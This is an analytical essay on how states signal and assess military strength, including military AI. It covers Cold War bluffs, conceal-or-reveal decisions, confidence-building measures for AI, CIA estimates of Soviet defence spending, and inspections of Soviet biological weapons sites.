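A live trial is direct evidence of what a system did that day, but the host can still stage it. In a drone light show, hundreds of aircraft hold formation by following precomputed routes, and a military audience could mistake a similar display for a swarm that reacts to events. Letting the visitors move the targets or jam the radio links halfway through would make the trial much harder to fake, but the trial would then be close to the negotiated tests that this approach is meant to avoid.

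Success in war is the hardest display of military capability to fake because the enemy is trying to prevent it. But observers see the combined result of software, weapons, intelligence and people. A successful strike shows that the whole force can find and hit a target, but reveals much less about each part's contribution.

### Displays that misled

In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new long-range bombers, which NATO called Bisons, past foreign air attachés near Moscow. According to the usual account, some of the aircraft circled back out of sight and flew past again, so the attachés counted more bombers than there were. American analysts used the count to estimate Soviet production and forecast a force of several hundred by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union never built that force. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956, and the photographs showed far fewer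 bombers than the forecasts implied.

Nikita Khrushchev then did much the same with missiles. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was an index, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. His claim that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages was a signal, but Sputnik made it believable. Fear of a "missile gap" became an issue in the American election of 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had deployed only a small fraction of the missiles Americans had feared. By then the United States was well into a large missile programme of its own, so the bluff probably left the Soviet Union worse off.

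In both cases, observers saw something real but drew the wrong conclusion about numbers. That error is less likely with software, since a state with one working copy of a model can easily make more. But a false claim about AI could last longer, because aerial photographs eventually exposed both Soviet bluffs, and a photograph can't show how good a model is.

A display can also make the weaker side look stronger without any false claim. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet designers during the Cold War crowded missiles, guns and antennas onto the decks of their warships, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive. Holmes sees a similar problem with China's modern destroyers, which look like American ones from outside and may or may not match them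 in battle.

The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that observers' biases and their organizations' interests also influence which indicators they find credible, so political leaders and intelligence agencies may judge the same rival differently. The missile gap fits this argument because the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did.

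Even undisputed evidence can mislead a rival about intentions. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which American participants tried to reassure the Chinese team by moving an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. Both teams knew exactly where the carrier was, but the Chinese participants concluded that it was now harder to hit and in an ideal place to launch attacks.

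### When a state should reveal a secret capability

A state with a real advantage still has to decide whether to show it. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) studies capabilities that depend on secrecy, such as the methods the US Navy used to track Soviet missile submarines. Revealing such a capability invites countermeasures, but a rival can't be deterred by one it doesn't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but it deters nobody because Moscow has not yet announced it.

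Green and Long argue that states in long peacetime rivalries have more reason to reveal secret capabilities than most earlier scholars thought, because a rival's respect can benefit a state politically for years. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

Suppose a secret capability would be worth 10 to a state in a war, and the chance of war is 10 per cent, so its expected military value is 1. Revealing it would bring a political gain of 0.5. The state should reveal it if the rival could then remove 30 per cent of its value, a loss of 0.3, but should keep the capability secret if the rival could remove 90 per cent, a loss of 0.9.

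A cyber tool built on one flaw in a rival's network belongs in the 90 per cent case, because the rival can repair the flaw. But if an AI system can keep finding enough new flaws to replace two-thirds of what the state loses, the net loss from revealing the tool falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The state could also demonstrate the system on software that neither side depends on. Commercial developers already provide demonstrations of this kind, without any government having to reveal a weapon of its own. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the April release of Mythos, a model by the US company Anthropic with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, heightened concern about AI risks at high levels in both Washington and Beijing.

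A drone swarm is closer to the 30 per cent case. A fly-past or exercise shows that the drones exist and can work together, while the code that coordinates them stays hidden. The rival may respond with jammers or cheap interceptors, but it has to build and deploy them without being sure they will work. Stealth aircraft had similar advantages. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and B-2 among its case studies of how governments reveal weapons for strategic effect. Another article in War on the Rocks lists both among the disclosures that worked against the Soviet Union.

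The same state may want to hide its swarm in a crisis. If the chance of war rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected loss from revealing the swarm rises from 0.3 to 1.5, and the state will show it only if the political gain has at least tripled. So rivals may learn less about each other during a crisis, when a mistaken estimate is most dangerous.

The rule is least encouraging for a planning model. A rival cannot see such a model at work, so a claim about its quality brings little political gain. Showing the model in enough detail to convince the rival could reveal how to feed it false information. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective. She thinks it is especially hard for states to signal their strength by displaying AI, because AI is opaque and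 states have incentives to keep it secret.

Holmes suggests that because a capability is the ability to do a task, a state can show that it can do the task while hiding how. It could, for example, invite foreign officers to a war game against its planning model. They would learn how well the model plays, but after enough games they would also learn its usual tactics. Holmes adds that total secrecy also weakens a military, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly.

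Disclosure may also help states other than the intended audience. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that technology spreads once a state reveals a secret capability. Just learning that an AI method works may save a competitor months of research.

### AI in the war with Iran

The American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 let other governments watch AI in use. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet that September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in that war. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports his remarks. His remarks are good evidence that a senior Chinese official wants others to take American military AI seriously, but weaker evidence of what Chinese intelligence knows about it,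 since a security minister also has reasons to stress foreign threats at home.

Chen's remarks also do not show how much AI added to the strikes. Measuring that would require knowing how the same forces would have done with older software and human analysts, which the war does not reveal. Results against Iran may also not carry over to a war with China, because Chinese forces would have different defences and could prepare for methods they had already seen.

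The war also produced a warning about unreliable AI. In a 2026 War on the Rocks article, Erica Lonergan refers to a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the operation. A rival who looked only at successful strikes would miss such failures, which armed forces seldom publicize.

### Hotlines, markings and rules of the road

The other half of this position is to exchange information through confidence-building measures. Horowitz and Scharre list a wide range of them for military AI and set out the drawbacks of each. They offer the list as a basis for discussion and don't endorse every item.

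The most promising idea is probably an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would set rules for how drones and uncrewed ships behave when they meet another state's forces. Outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance or fires first, even though they can't read its code. A state could also declare a rule by itself, for example that its uncrewed ships will fire only if fired on. Such rules last only while states gain from following them. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to obey the old law on stopping merchant ships, and the law collapsed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued.

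Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states publish how they test military AI while keeping the results secret. This would reassure a rival worried about accidents, but a rival that copied good testing methods could field more effective weapons. They also propose that nuclear powers promise human control over every launch decision. They think cheating on that promise would matter relatively little because most states would make it only if they already planned to keep humans in charge. For the same reason, a rival would learn little from the promise.

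Proposals from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing focus on cyberattacks and nuclear command. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University set them out in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

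A hotline could let one side explain that an automated cyber operation was an accident before the other retaliated. The explanation would not prove it was an accident, since a deliberate attacker could say the same thing. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that anyone would answer in time. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she expects them to stay silent until their leaders decide how to respond, which may take days. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both also declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI.

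Lonergan is cautiously hopeful about such measures. In War on the Rocks, she points out that Washington used its 1963 hotline with Moscow to prevent misjudgements during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and that Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But states can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information under the Vienna Document. Negotiators may also come to value the talks more than any military benefit. She thinks the measures are unlikely to deter an aggressor, although a sudden break with agreed practices could give early warning of aggression.

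Her 2025 essay adds difficulties specific to AI. Nobody knows how fast the technology will advance or which military uses will matter most, so governments may misread what they are shown. Private firms lead AI development, and their interests may differ from their governments'. The models are also opaque, sometimes even to the engineers who built them, which limits how much an honest official could explain.

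Most of these measures would help rivals avoid accidents without telling them who would win a war, but talks can still reveal something about strength. Jeannette Chu, a former US export-control official in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Chow also quotes her as saying that without talks the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, advises Washington to involve AI developers so that its own negotiators don't give away secrets by accident. If each government expects the other to use the talks for spying, both have reason to send delegates who know little about their most capable systems.

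## How well the West estimated Soviet military spending and economic capacity

A government that can neither inspect its rival's forces nor hold candid talks with it has to estimate the rival's strength from outside. The longest attempt on record is the US Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) study of the Soviet economy and armed forces, which ran from the early 1950s until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Besides counting weapons, the CIA wanted to know what share of Soviet output went to defence, because a state that spends 5% of its output on defence has more room to expand its forces than one that already spends 25%.

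Moscow's published defence budget did not help Western analysts estimate Soviet military spending, because the government hid weapons purchases and military research under civilian headings. The published figure stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles a year throughout the 1970s and early 1980s. In 1980 that was only 2.8 per cent of gross national product (GNP, the value of everything a country produces), as Harrison (2003) calculates in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* According to the Hoover Institution, Soviet citizens spent more on sugar and sweets in state shops than the official defence budget.

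### Pricing an army block by block

The CIA ignored the official figure and built its own with what it called the building-block method. Analysts used intelligence to estimate how many soldiers, tanks, aircraft, ships and missiles the Soviet Union bought or kept in service each year, and multiplied each quantity by an estimate of what the item would cost in the United States. They added the costs of operations, maintenance, construction and research to get a total in dollars. To convert this total into rubles, they used Soviet prices where they knew them, and elsewhere the ratio of ruble to dollar prices for similar goods. They then divided the ruble total by an estimate of Soviet GNP to estimate the military's share of the economy.

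The CIA explained that it used money as a common unit because missiles, planes and men can't be added together directly. Prices also partly reflect quality, since better things usually cost more.

Suppose the Soviet army bought 2,000 tanks in a year, and each would have cost $500,000 to build in an American factory, for a total of $1 billion. If analysts think a Soviet factory spends 0.4 rubles to make what an American one makes for a dollar, they will estimate that the tanks cost 400 million rubles. If the right ratio is 0.8, the tanks cost 800 million rubles. Correcting the ratio would double the tanks' estimated burden on the Soviet economy, even with no change in the number of tanks.

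Economic analysis could also expose bad military forecasts. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, former CIA analyst James Noren describes how the agency's economists challenged a forecast of fighter and missile production. They pointed out that meeting it would have required the electronics industry to grow far more than anyone expected.

### Why dollars made Soviet forces look larger

The choice of currency can decide which of two armed forces looks bigger. Suppose the Soviet Union has 4 million soldiers and buys 1,000 aircraft a year, while the United States has 2 million soldiers and buys 2,000 aircraft. A soldier costs $20,000 a year in the United States but 2,000 rubles in the Soviet Union, which relies on conscripts. An aircraft costs $20 million in the United States and 10 million rubles in the Soviet Union.

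| Prices used | Soviet forces | US forces | Soviet total as a share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 80 + 20 = 100 billion | 40 + 40 = 80 billion | 125% |
| Rubles | 8 + 10 = 18 billion | 4 + 20 = 24 billion | 75% |

Economists call this the index-number problem. Each country buys more of what is cheap at home, so its forces look more expensive at the other country's prices. Noren explains that a dollar comparison roughly shows how well each country could produce the Soviet mix of goods, while a ruble comparison shows how well each could produce the American mix. For whole economies, the CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two, which is about 97 per cent in this example. A committee of economists chaired by James Millar reviewed the CIA's work for Congress in the late 1980s and considered such averages meaningless.

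Comparisons of military spending used dollars alone. In *A Dollar Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1965-1975*, the CIA put the cost of Soviet programmes in 1975 at about $114 billion, more than 40 per cent above the American figure of $80 billion. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued in articles from 1980 onwards that index-number bias distorted such figures. Noren accepts that dollar prices made Soviet spending look larger relative to American spending, but his numbers suggest the effect was modest. In one comparison for the 1970s, Soviet programmes were 36 per cent larger than American ones in dollars and 29 per cent larger in rubles. A later calculation for 1973 to 1987 gave 21 and 7 per cent respectively.

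The ruble figures are the weaker part of this defence, because analysts had no Soviet prices for American weapons and had to estimate them indirectly. Some advanced American equipment may have had no meaningful ruble price, if no Soviet factory could have made it. The choice of countries mattered as much as the choice of currency. The CIA found that from 1976 to 1986, NATO's programmes cost 15 per cent more than those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

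### The revision of 1976

The CIA's largest correction was to its estimate of the defence burden, the share of GNP spent on defence. In *Soviet Defense Spending*, it had put Soviet military and space spending at about 28 billion rubles in 1974, growing about 3 per cent a year. Others in Washington already thought this was too low. In September 1975 the Pentagon's director of net assessment wrote to the staff of a congressional committee that the true burden was more likely to be 10 to 20 per cent of GNP than the CIA's 6 to 8 per cent (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975). Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified that the Soviet Union had consistently spent 15 per cent and that earlier estimates had been wrong.

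In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1970 from 29 billion rubles to 40–50 billion, and its estimate for 1975 from 34 billion to 55–60 billion. Its estimate of the defence share of GNP rose to 11–13 per cent. According to Noren, about 90 per cent of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. Soviet industry needed more resources than the CIA had thought to make the same weapons. The CIA had not discovered a larger army or changed its assessment of what Soviet forces could do.

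The error was larger for weapons than for total military spending. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press article from the time, reports that the CIA had earlier estimated that the share spent on military hardware and construction fell from about 40 per cent in 1960 to about 20 per cent in 1972. In the revised figures, the share was about 40 per cent from 1970 onward. Since the estimate of total spending had also roughly doubled, the estimate for hardware and construction was about four times its previous level.

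Critics also disputed what had prompted the change. A figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, far above the CIA's own, had reached the West through secret sources. The CIA maintained that its work on prices would have led to the revision anyway, but its critics did not believe this. In July 1976 the British defence secretary told Parliament that his government had also recently revised its estimate, to between 11 and 12 per cent of GNP (Hansard, 1976). This is weak confirmation, because the two allies probably shared much of their evidence.

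### Seven years to notice a slowdown

Soviet purchases of weapons stopped growing in the mid-1970s, but the CIA did not notice until 1982. Its *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which covered 1967 to 1977, reported that total defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. In April 1981 a study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to pay for everything under way. The CIA announced the correction in 1983, saying purchases had levelled off in 1976. Three years later it agreed with the DIA that the slowdown in spending had begun in 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

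Such an error compounds, so an analyst who assumes growth of 4.5 per cent a year in purchases that are actually flat will overestimate them by 36 per cent after seven years. Noren thinks the delay came partly from analysts' reluctance to accept new evidence and entertain unconventional views. After the analysts accepted the evidence, senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the new figures, which arrived just as President Ronald Reagan's military buildup was accelerating.

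The reason for the plateau was even harder to establish. The CIA suggested technical delays, shortages of energy and raw materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. A draft paper that favoured the explanation that the slowdown was deliberate and written into the Soviet five-year plan was never published. A rival has to plan differently for a state that cannot build more weapons than for one that has chosen not to, but it cannot tell them apart by counting new weapons.

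### The size of the economy

Estimates of the burden also depended on the size of the Soviet economy, which the CIA probably overestimated. It put Soviet GNP at 60 per cent of US GNP in 1976 and, in a later paper, at 55 per cent in 1983. To compare prices, it bought Soviet goods and asked American manufacturers what they would charge for similar ones. These comparisons took too little account of the poor quality of Soviet goods, and the CIA warned that its ratios were upper bounds. Noren thinks realistic corrections would lower a ratio of 50 per cent to no less than 40 per cent. Charles Wolf of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, put the true ratio at no more than 30 per cent.

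Wolf also thought the military burden was close to 25 per cent of GNP, while the CIA's estimates ranged from 11 to 15. If the CIA was right about the volume of military spending, but the Soviet economy was 30 per cent of the size of America's rather than 50, a burden of 15 per cent would become 25, consistent with Wolf's estimate. This check is rough because the CIA calculated the burden in rubles and the ratio of the economies partly in dollars.

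The CIA was better at judging the direction of the Soviet economy. By 1964 it was reporting that Soviet growth had slowed, which calmed fears that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States. In the early 1980s it projected growth of about 2 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. Noren calls its medium- and long-term forecasts remarkably accurate, but he compares them with the CIA's own later growth estimates. An error in how the agency measured output would affect both the forecasts and the estimates, and Wolf believes the agency persistently overestimated growth by at least two percentage points.

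Predicting how long the Soviet economy could sustain its military effort was harder still. In March 1977 the CIA forecast that Soviet oil production would peak at 550 to 600 million tonnes a year by the early 1980s and then fall sharply. Production reached 616 million tonnes in 1983, dipped, and rose to 624 million in 1987 and 1988. The CIA correctly identified the problems that eventually reduced output, but it underestimated the reserves and Moscow's willingness to shift resources to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. Analysts could easily make a similar error about factories that could convert to arms production, because their wartime output depends on how much a government is willing to divert from the rest of the economy.

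### The figure Gorbachev disclosed

In May 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the defence budget for that year was 77.3 billion rubles, nearly four times the official figure of 20.2 billion. Judging by the Hoover Institution's account of how officials arrived at the new figure, it is a poor test of the Western estimates.

Senior Russian military sources later said that only four people had access to the true figure for Soviet military spending. In 1987 Oleg Beliakov, the party secretary for the defence industry, proposed constructing a figure acceptable for publication, which would include the 20 billion rubles already admitted and look no worse, as a share of output, than the military burden of Western countries. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected that the true figure would look too small. He argued that foreigners would not believe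 such a modest budget paid for forces equal to America's, and that convincing them would mean disclosing Soviet wages, prices and production costs as well.

Akhromeev was right to expect more questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* reported that the new total was close to many Western estimates, but the CIA concluded that the true figure for 1989 could be as high as 130 to 160 billion rubles. The agency suspected that even the Soviet government did not know the full extent of its subsidies to the defence industry. Dmitri Steinberg, an independent researcher who consulted officials in Moscow, put the upper limit at 133 billion rubles. In *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, Harrison judges the announced figure "probably better than a half-truth".

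Harrison compares the rival estimates for 1980, where the disagreement is clearest. They include figures from William Lee, a former CIA employee who became a critic of the agency, and from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
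| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet government, on the basis disclosed in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet government, as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

Internal Soviet documents have not settled how much the Soviet Union spent on its military. Harrison examined a photocopied report, supposedly by a Soviet official named Konoplev, that puts spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles, more than 50 per cent above every estimate in the table. Its main categories take exactly 40, 25, 10 and 10 per cent of the five-year total, but real accounts would not divide into such round shares. He scored its authenticity at 21 out of 40, or roughly even odds that it is genuine.

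There may be no single true figure for Soviet defence spending. *Many Burdens of Defense*, a paper published by the CIA, argues that Soviet prices were so artificial that it is very uncertain what the ruble cost of defence means. For example, the army paid conscripts far less than they could have earned as civilians, so its budget understated what the country gave up by keeping them in uniform.

### What the critics disagreed about

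In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts review the same secret evidence as his own analysts. The panel, called Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had concentrated on weapons and neglected Soviet intentions, which the panel saw as a drive for superiority. Team B's own forecast of perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 was about twice the actual number. The panel also found no evidence that Moscow had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might already be in service, reasoning that would prevent a lack of evidence from ever reassuring anyone.

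The economist Steven Rosefielde accepted the CIA's approach but thought analysts mistook improvements in quality for inflation. Suppose a new Soviet fighter costs 50 per cent more than the one it replaces. If the increase reflects better radar and engines, each aircraft represents 50 per cent more military investment, but if it is inflation, the air force is getting the same value as before. Analysts cannot tell which is right by counting fighters. Rosefielde believed that quality explained much more of the rise in weapons prices than analysts had assumed, and that by the 1980s the Soviet Union had substantially overtaken the United States in military capability.

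Using Soviet industrial statistics, Lee took the total output of the machinery industry, subtracted what went to civilian users, and attributed the rest to weapons. This method avoids pricing each weapon, but a small percentage error in total output becomes a larger one in the remainder. If output is 300 and civilian use is 240, the military gets 60. Overestimating output by 5 per cent adds 15 to that remainder, an error of 25 per cent. Soviet officials knew that foreigners might try this. A document from 1937 shows them worrying that published statistics would reveal how many weapons they were buying.

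After years of bitter argument, Lee, Rosefielde and the CIA ended up with similar ruble totals, but Lee and Rosefielde drew opposite conclusions from them. Rosefielde thought the United States was unprepared for war, while Lee thought the Soviet economy had reached its limit, so arms control would rescue Moscow from a race it was about to lose. Even with an agreed estimate of the burden, Washington would not have known whether to fear Soviet determination or exploit Soviet weakness.

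*Soviet Defense Spending* (Firth and Noren, 1998) defends the CIA's record. It argues that without the agency's estimates, Americans would have been more alarmed and spent much more on defence, because alternative calculations showed Soviet spending growing by more than 10 per cent a year. Noren, a former CIA analyst, has an interest in this conclusion, and some evidence in his own chapter weighs against it. William Kaufman, a Pentagon consultant in the 1970s, recalled relying on the CIA's figures to argue for larger US budgets. The dollar comparisons also became less popular in Washington once they showed Soviet costs falling below American ones.

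Outsiders could not easily judge these disputes. *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure* (Becker, 1980) attributes the controversy partly to the CIA's reluctance to reveal its sources and methods. A government that studies a rival in secret may therefore have trouble convincing its own legislature, let alone its allies, that its estimates are sound.

### Software resembles the ruble estimates

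The CIA's most reliable figures were its counts of deployed weapons. The 1976 revision left them largely unchanged, and Noren reports that better technical collection was improving them just as confidence in the spending estimates fell. Weapons in storage were harder to count. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 nuclear warheads, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed.

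Estimates of cost, quality, economic burden and endurance were much worse, because analysts had to infer these from what they could observe. Assessing military AI mostly requires the same kind of inference. Outsiders can count drones on an airfield and estimate the chips in a large data centre. To estimate military strength from those figures, they have to assume how good the software is and how much of the computing power the armed forces use. Even with an accurate count, a wrong assumption about either could double or halve the answer, as the wrong ruble prices did.

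Spending is also a poorer guide to AI capability than it was to tank forces. The building-block method multiplies a quantity by a price, but an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing, and a cheaply trained model can outperform an expensive one. Much of the spending on models with military uses comes from private companies, so it would not appear even in an accurate defence budget. Analysts already struggle to estimate ordinary military spending. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* finds that arguments about Chinese spending closely resemble the earlier ones about the Soviet Union, and it recommends that Washington train new economists for the work.

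AI analysts have one advantage over the CIA's economists because they can buy access to a rival's commercial models and test them directly. But they have much less time to correct mistakes. The CIA was wrong about Soviet procurement for seven years, which left it with the wrong growth rate for forces that changed slowly. The gap in benchmark scores between the best Chinese and American models, by contrast, narrowed sharply during 2026.

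## Whether inspectors could find hidden weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq

The CIA had to assess the Soviet Union from a distance. Inspectors who can enter buildings, take samples and question staff should learn more, and inspections in the 1990s tested this. British and American teams visited Soviet laboratories that had secretly worked on biological weapons, and United Nations teams searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their experience bears on two disputed questions: whether inspectors on the ground can find what a determined state is hiding, and whether a state with nothing to hide can prove it.

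### Weapons research under civilian cover

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that a British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention.

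In 1973 Moscow created Biopreparat, an association of about 40 research and production sites that officially belonged to the civilian biotechnology industry. Biopreparat did some real civilian work, but the Defence Ministry funded the association and a lieutenant general headed it, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999).

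Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They drew on interviews with Soviet scientists, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), Zilinskas notes that the programme was classified more highly than the nuclear weapons programme because the Biological Weapons Convention was about to make it illegal. Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the generals planned to use the weapons, so no defector from Biopreparat could reveal the whole programme.

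The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. American analysts did not know to look for evidence of an outbreak until reports of one reached the Western press that October. They then went back over the satellite images and intercepted messages already in their files from the spring, and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister, as Wampler and Blanton describe in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001).

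Moscow blamed tainted meat, which can also cause anthrax. When Soviet doctors presented this account in the United States in 1988, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible. But pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, the Soviet security service, and these showed that victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, let Meselson investigate in the city. His team mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Some Russian officials still blame the meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World*.

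Internal Soviet papers show how the original lie about the accident made it harder to tell the truth later. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information about it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reports that the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected because an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet denials. The Foreign Ministry dropped the idea within a day.

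### What a defector told the inspectors to look for

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American agencies had been collecting signs of a Soviet biological weapons programme for years, but only his account convinced their leaders to act. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman describes the letter as highly selective. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, used talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

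Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when British and American leaders or officials pressed Moscow to close the programme, without success. He is certain that Gorbachev knew of the programme, but also finds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. Even an honest Soviet leader might therefore have given inspectors a false declaration.

The Soviet government agreed to visits. The two sides spent months negotiating the length of each visit, the size of the team and the conditions of access, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 a British and American team went to four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsovo in Siberia,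 technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts claimed that test chambers were for agricultural projects and milling machines were for grinding salt.

The visitors left more suspicious than they arrived, but without conclusive proof. As an article on openDemocracy points out, peaceful biotechnology needs much the same equipment as weapons work, and the treaty permits research on defences. The visitors could tell that a cover story was false because Pasechnik had told them what the rooms were for. Without that knowledge, inspectors would have seen some laboratories, been refused entry to a few others, and probably left unsure whether the work was for weapons.

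### How the trilateral process collapsed

Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a programme of visits, which became known as the trilateral process. Its terms looked generous, since visitors could go to any non-military biological site at short notice. In 1993 and 1994 they visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk. At the new sites they found test chambers, production equipment in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines.

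Russian officials limited these visits by defining what counted as a site. Where a plant shared its grounds with other suspicious organizations, they used legal boundaries to keep visitors out of the neighbouring buildings, or offered access in exchange for one of the visitors' four visits. They also insisted on inspecting Western sites in return, which extended the transparency-security tradeoff to commercial secrets. Pfizer, an American drug company, was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. The industry's anger later helped lead Washington to reject an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

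The process ended in 1996 without any visits to the military laboratories at the centre of the programme. According to Leitenberg, three of them were still closed to outsiders in 2014. But American and European programmes that paid to convert the civilian sites gained regular access to them and could confirm that the work there was now peaceful. Funding for unemployed scientists achieved more than the right to inspect had, though only at sites whose directors needed the money.

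### Stepnogorsk

The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was one of six that Biopreparat kept in reserve for what officials called the "special time", meaning mobilization for total war. Construction began in 1982 in the grounds of Progress, a working civilian biotechnology plant that hid its purpose and supplied it with electricity, heat and specialists. The weapons plant occupied about two square kilometres and had 25 buildings. Its staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. In peacetime they tested production methods and made small amounts of civilian products such as vaccines and herbicides.

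Western experts estimated that, once mobilized, Stepnogorsk could make 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months. According to Bozheyeva and colleagues, the plant's fermenters could produce 1.5 tonnes of concentrated bacteria in a three-day cycle. If the cycles did not overlap, ten months would yield about 150 tonnes. The higher estimate either assumed overlapping cycles or was too high, and nobody knows which because the plant never ran at full capacity.

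An outside observer would have found it hard to distinguish the plant from Progress. The storage and filling bunkers had concrete walls two metres thick, but soil and grass covered them, so they looked like small hills. An inspector inside would have had an easier task than the team that visited the laboratories in 1991, because making vaccines does not require blast-proof bunkers or machines for filling bomblets. A dormant weapons plant is therefore easier to recognize from inside than a laboratory, if inspectors know where it is and can get in.

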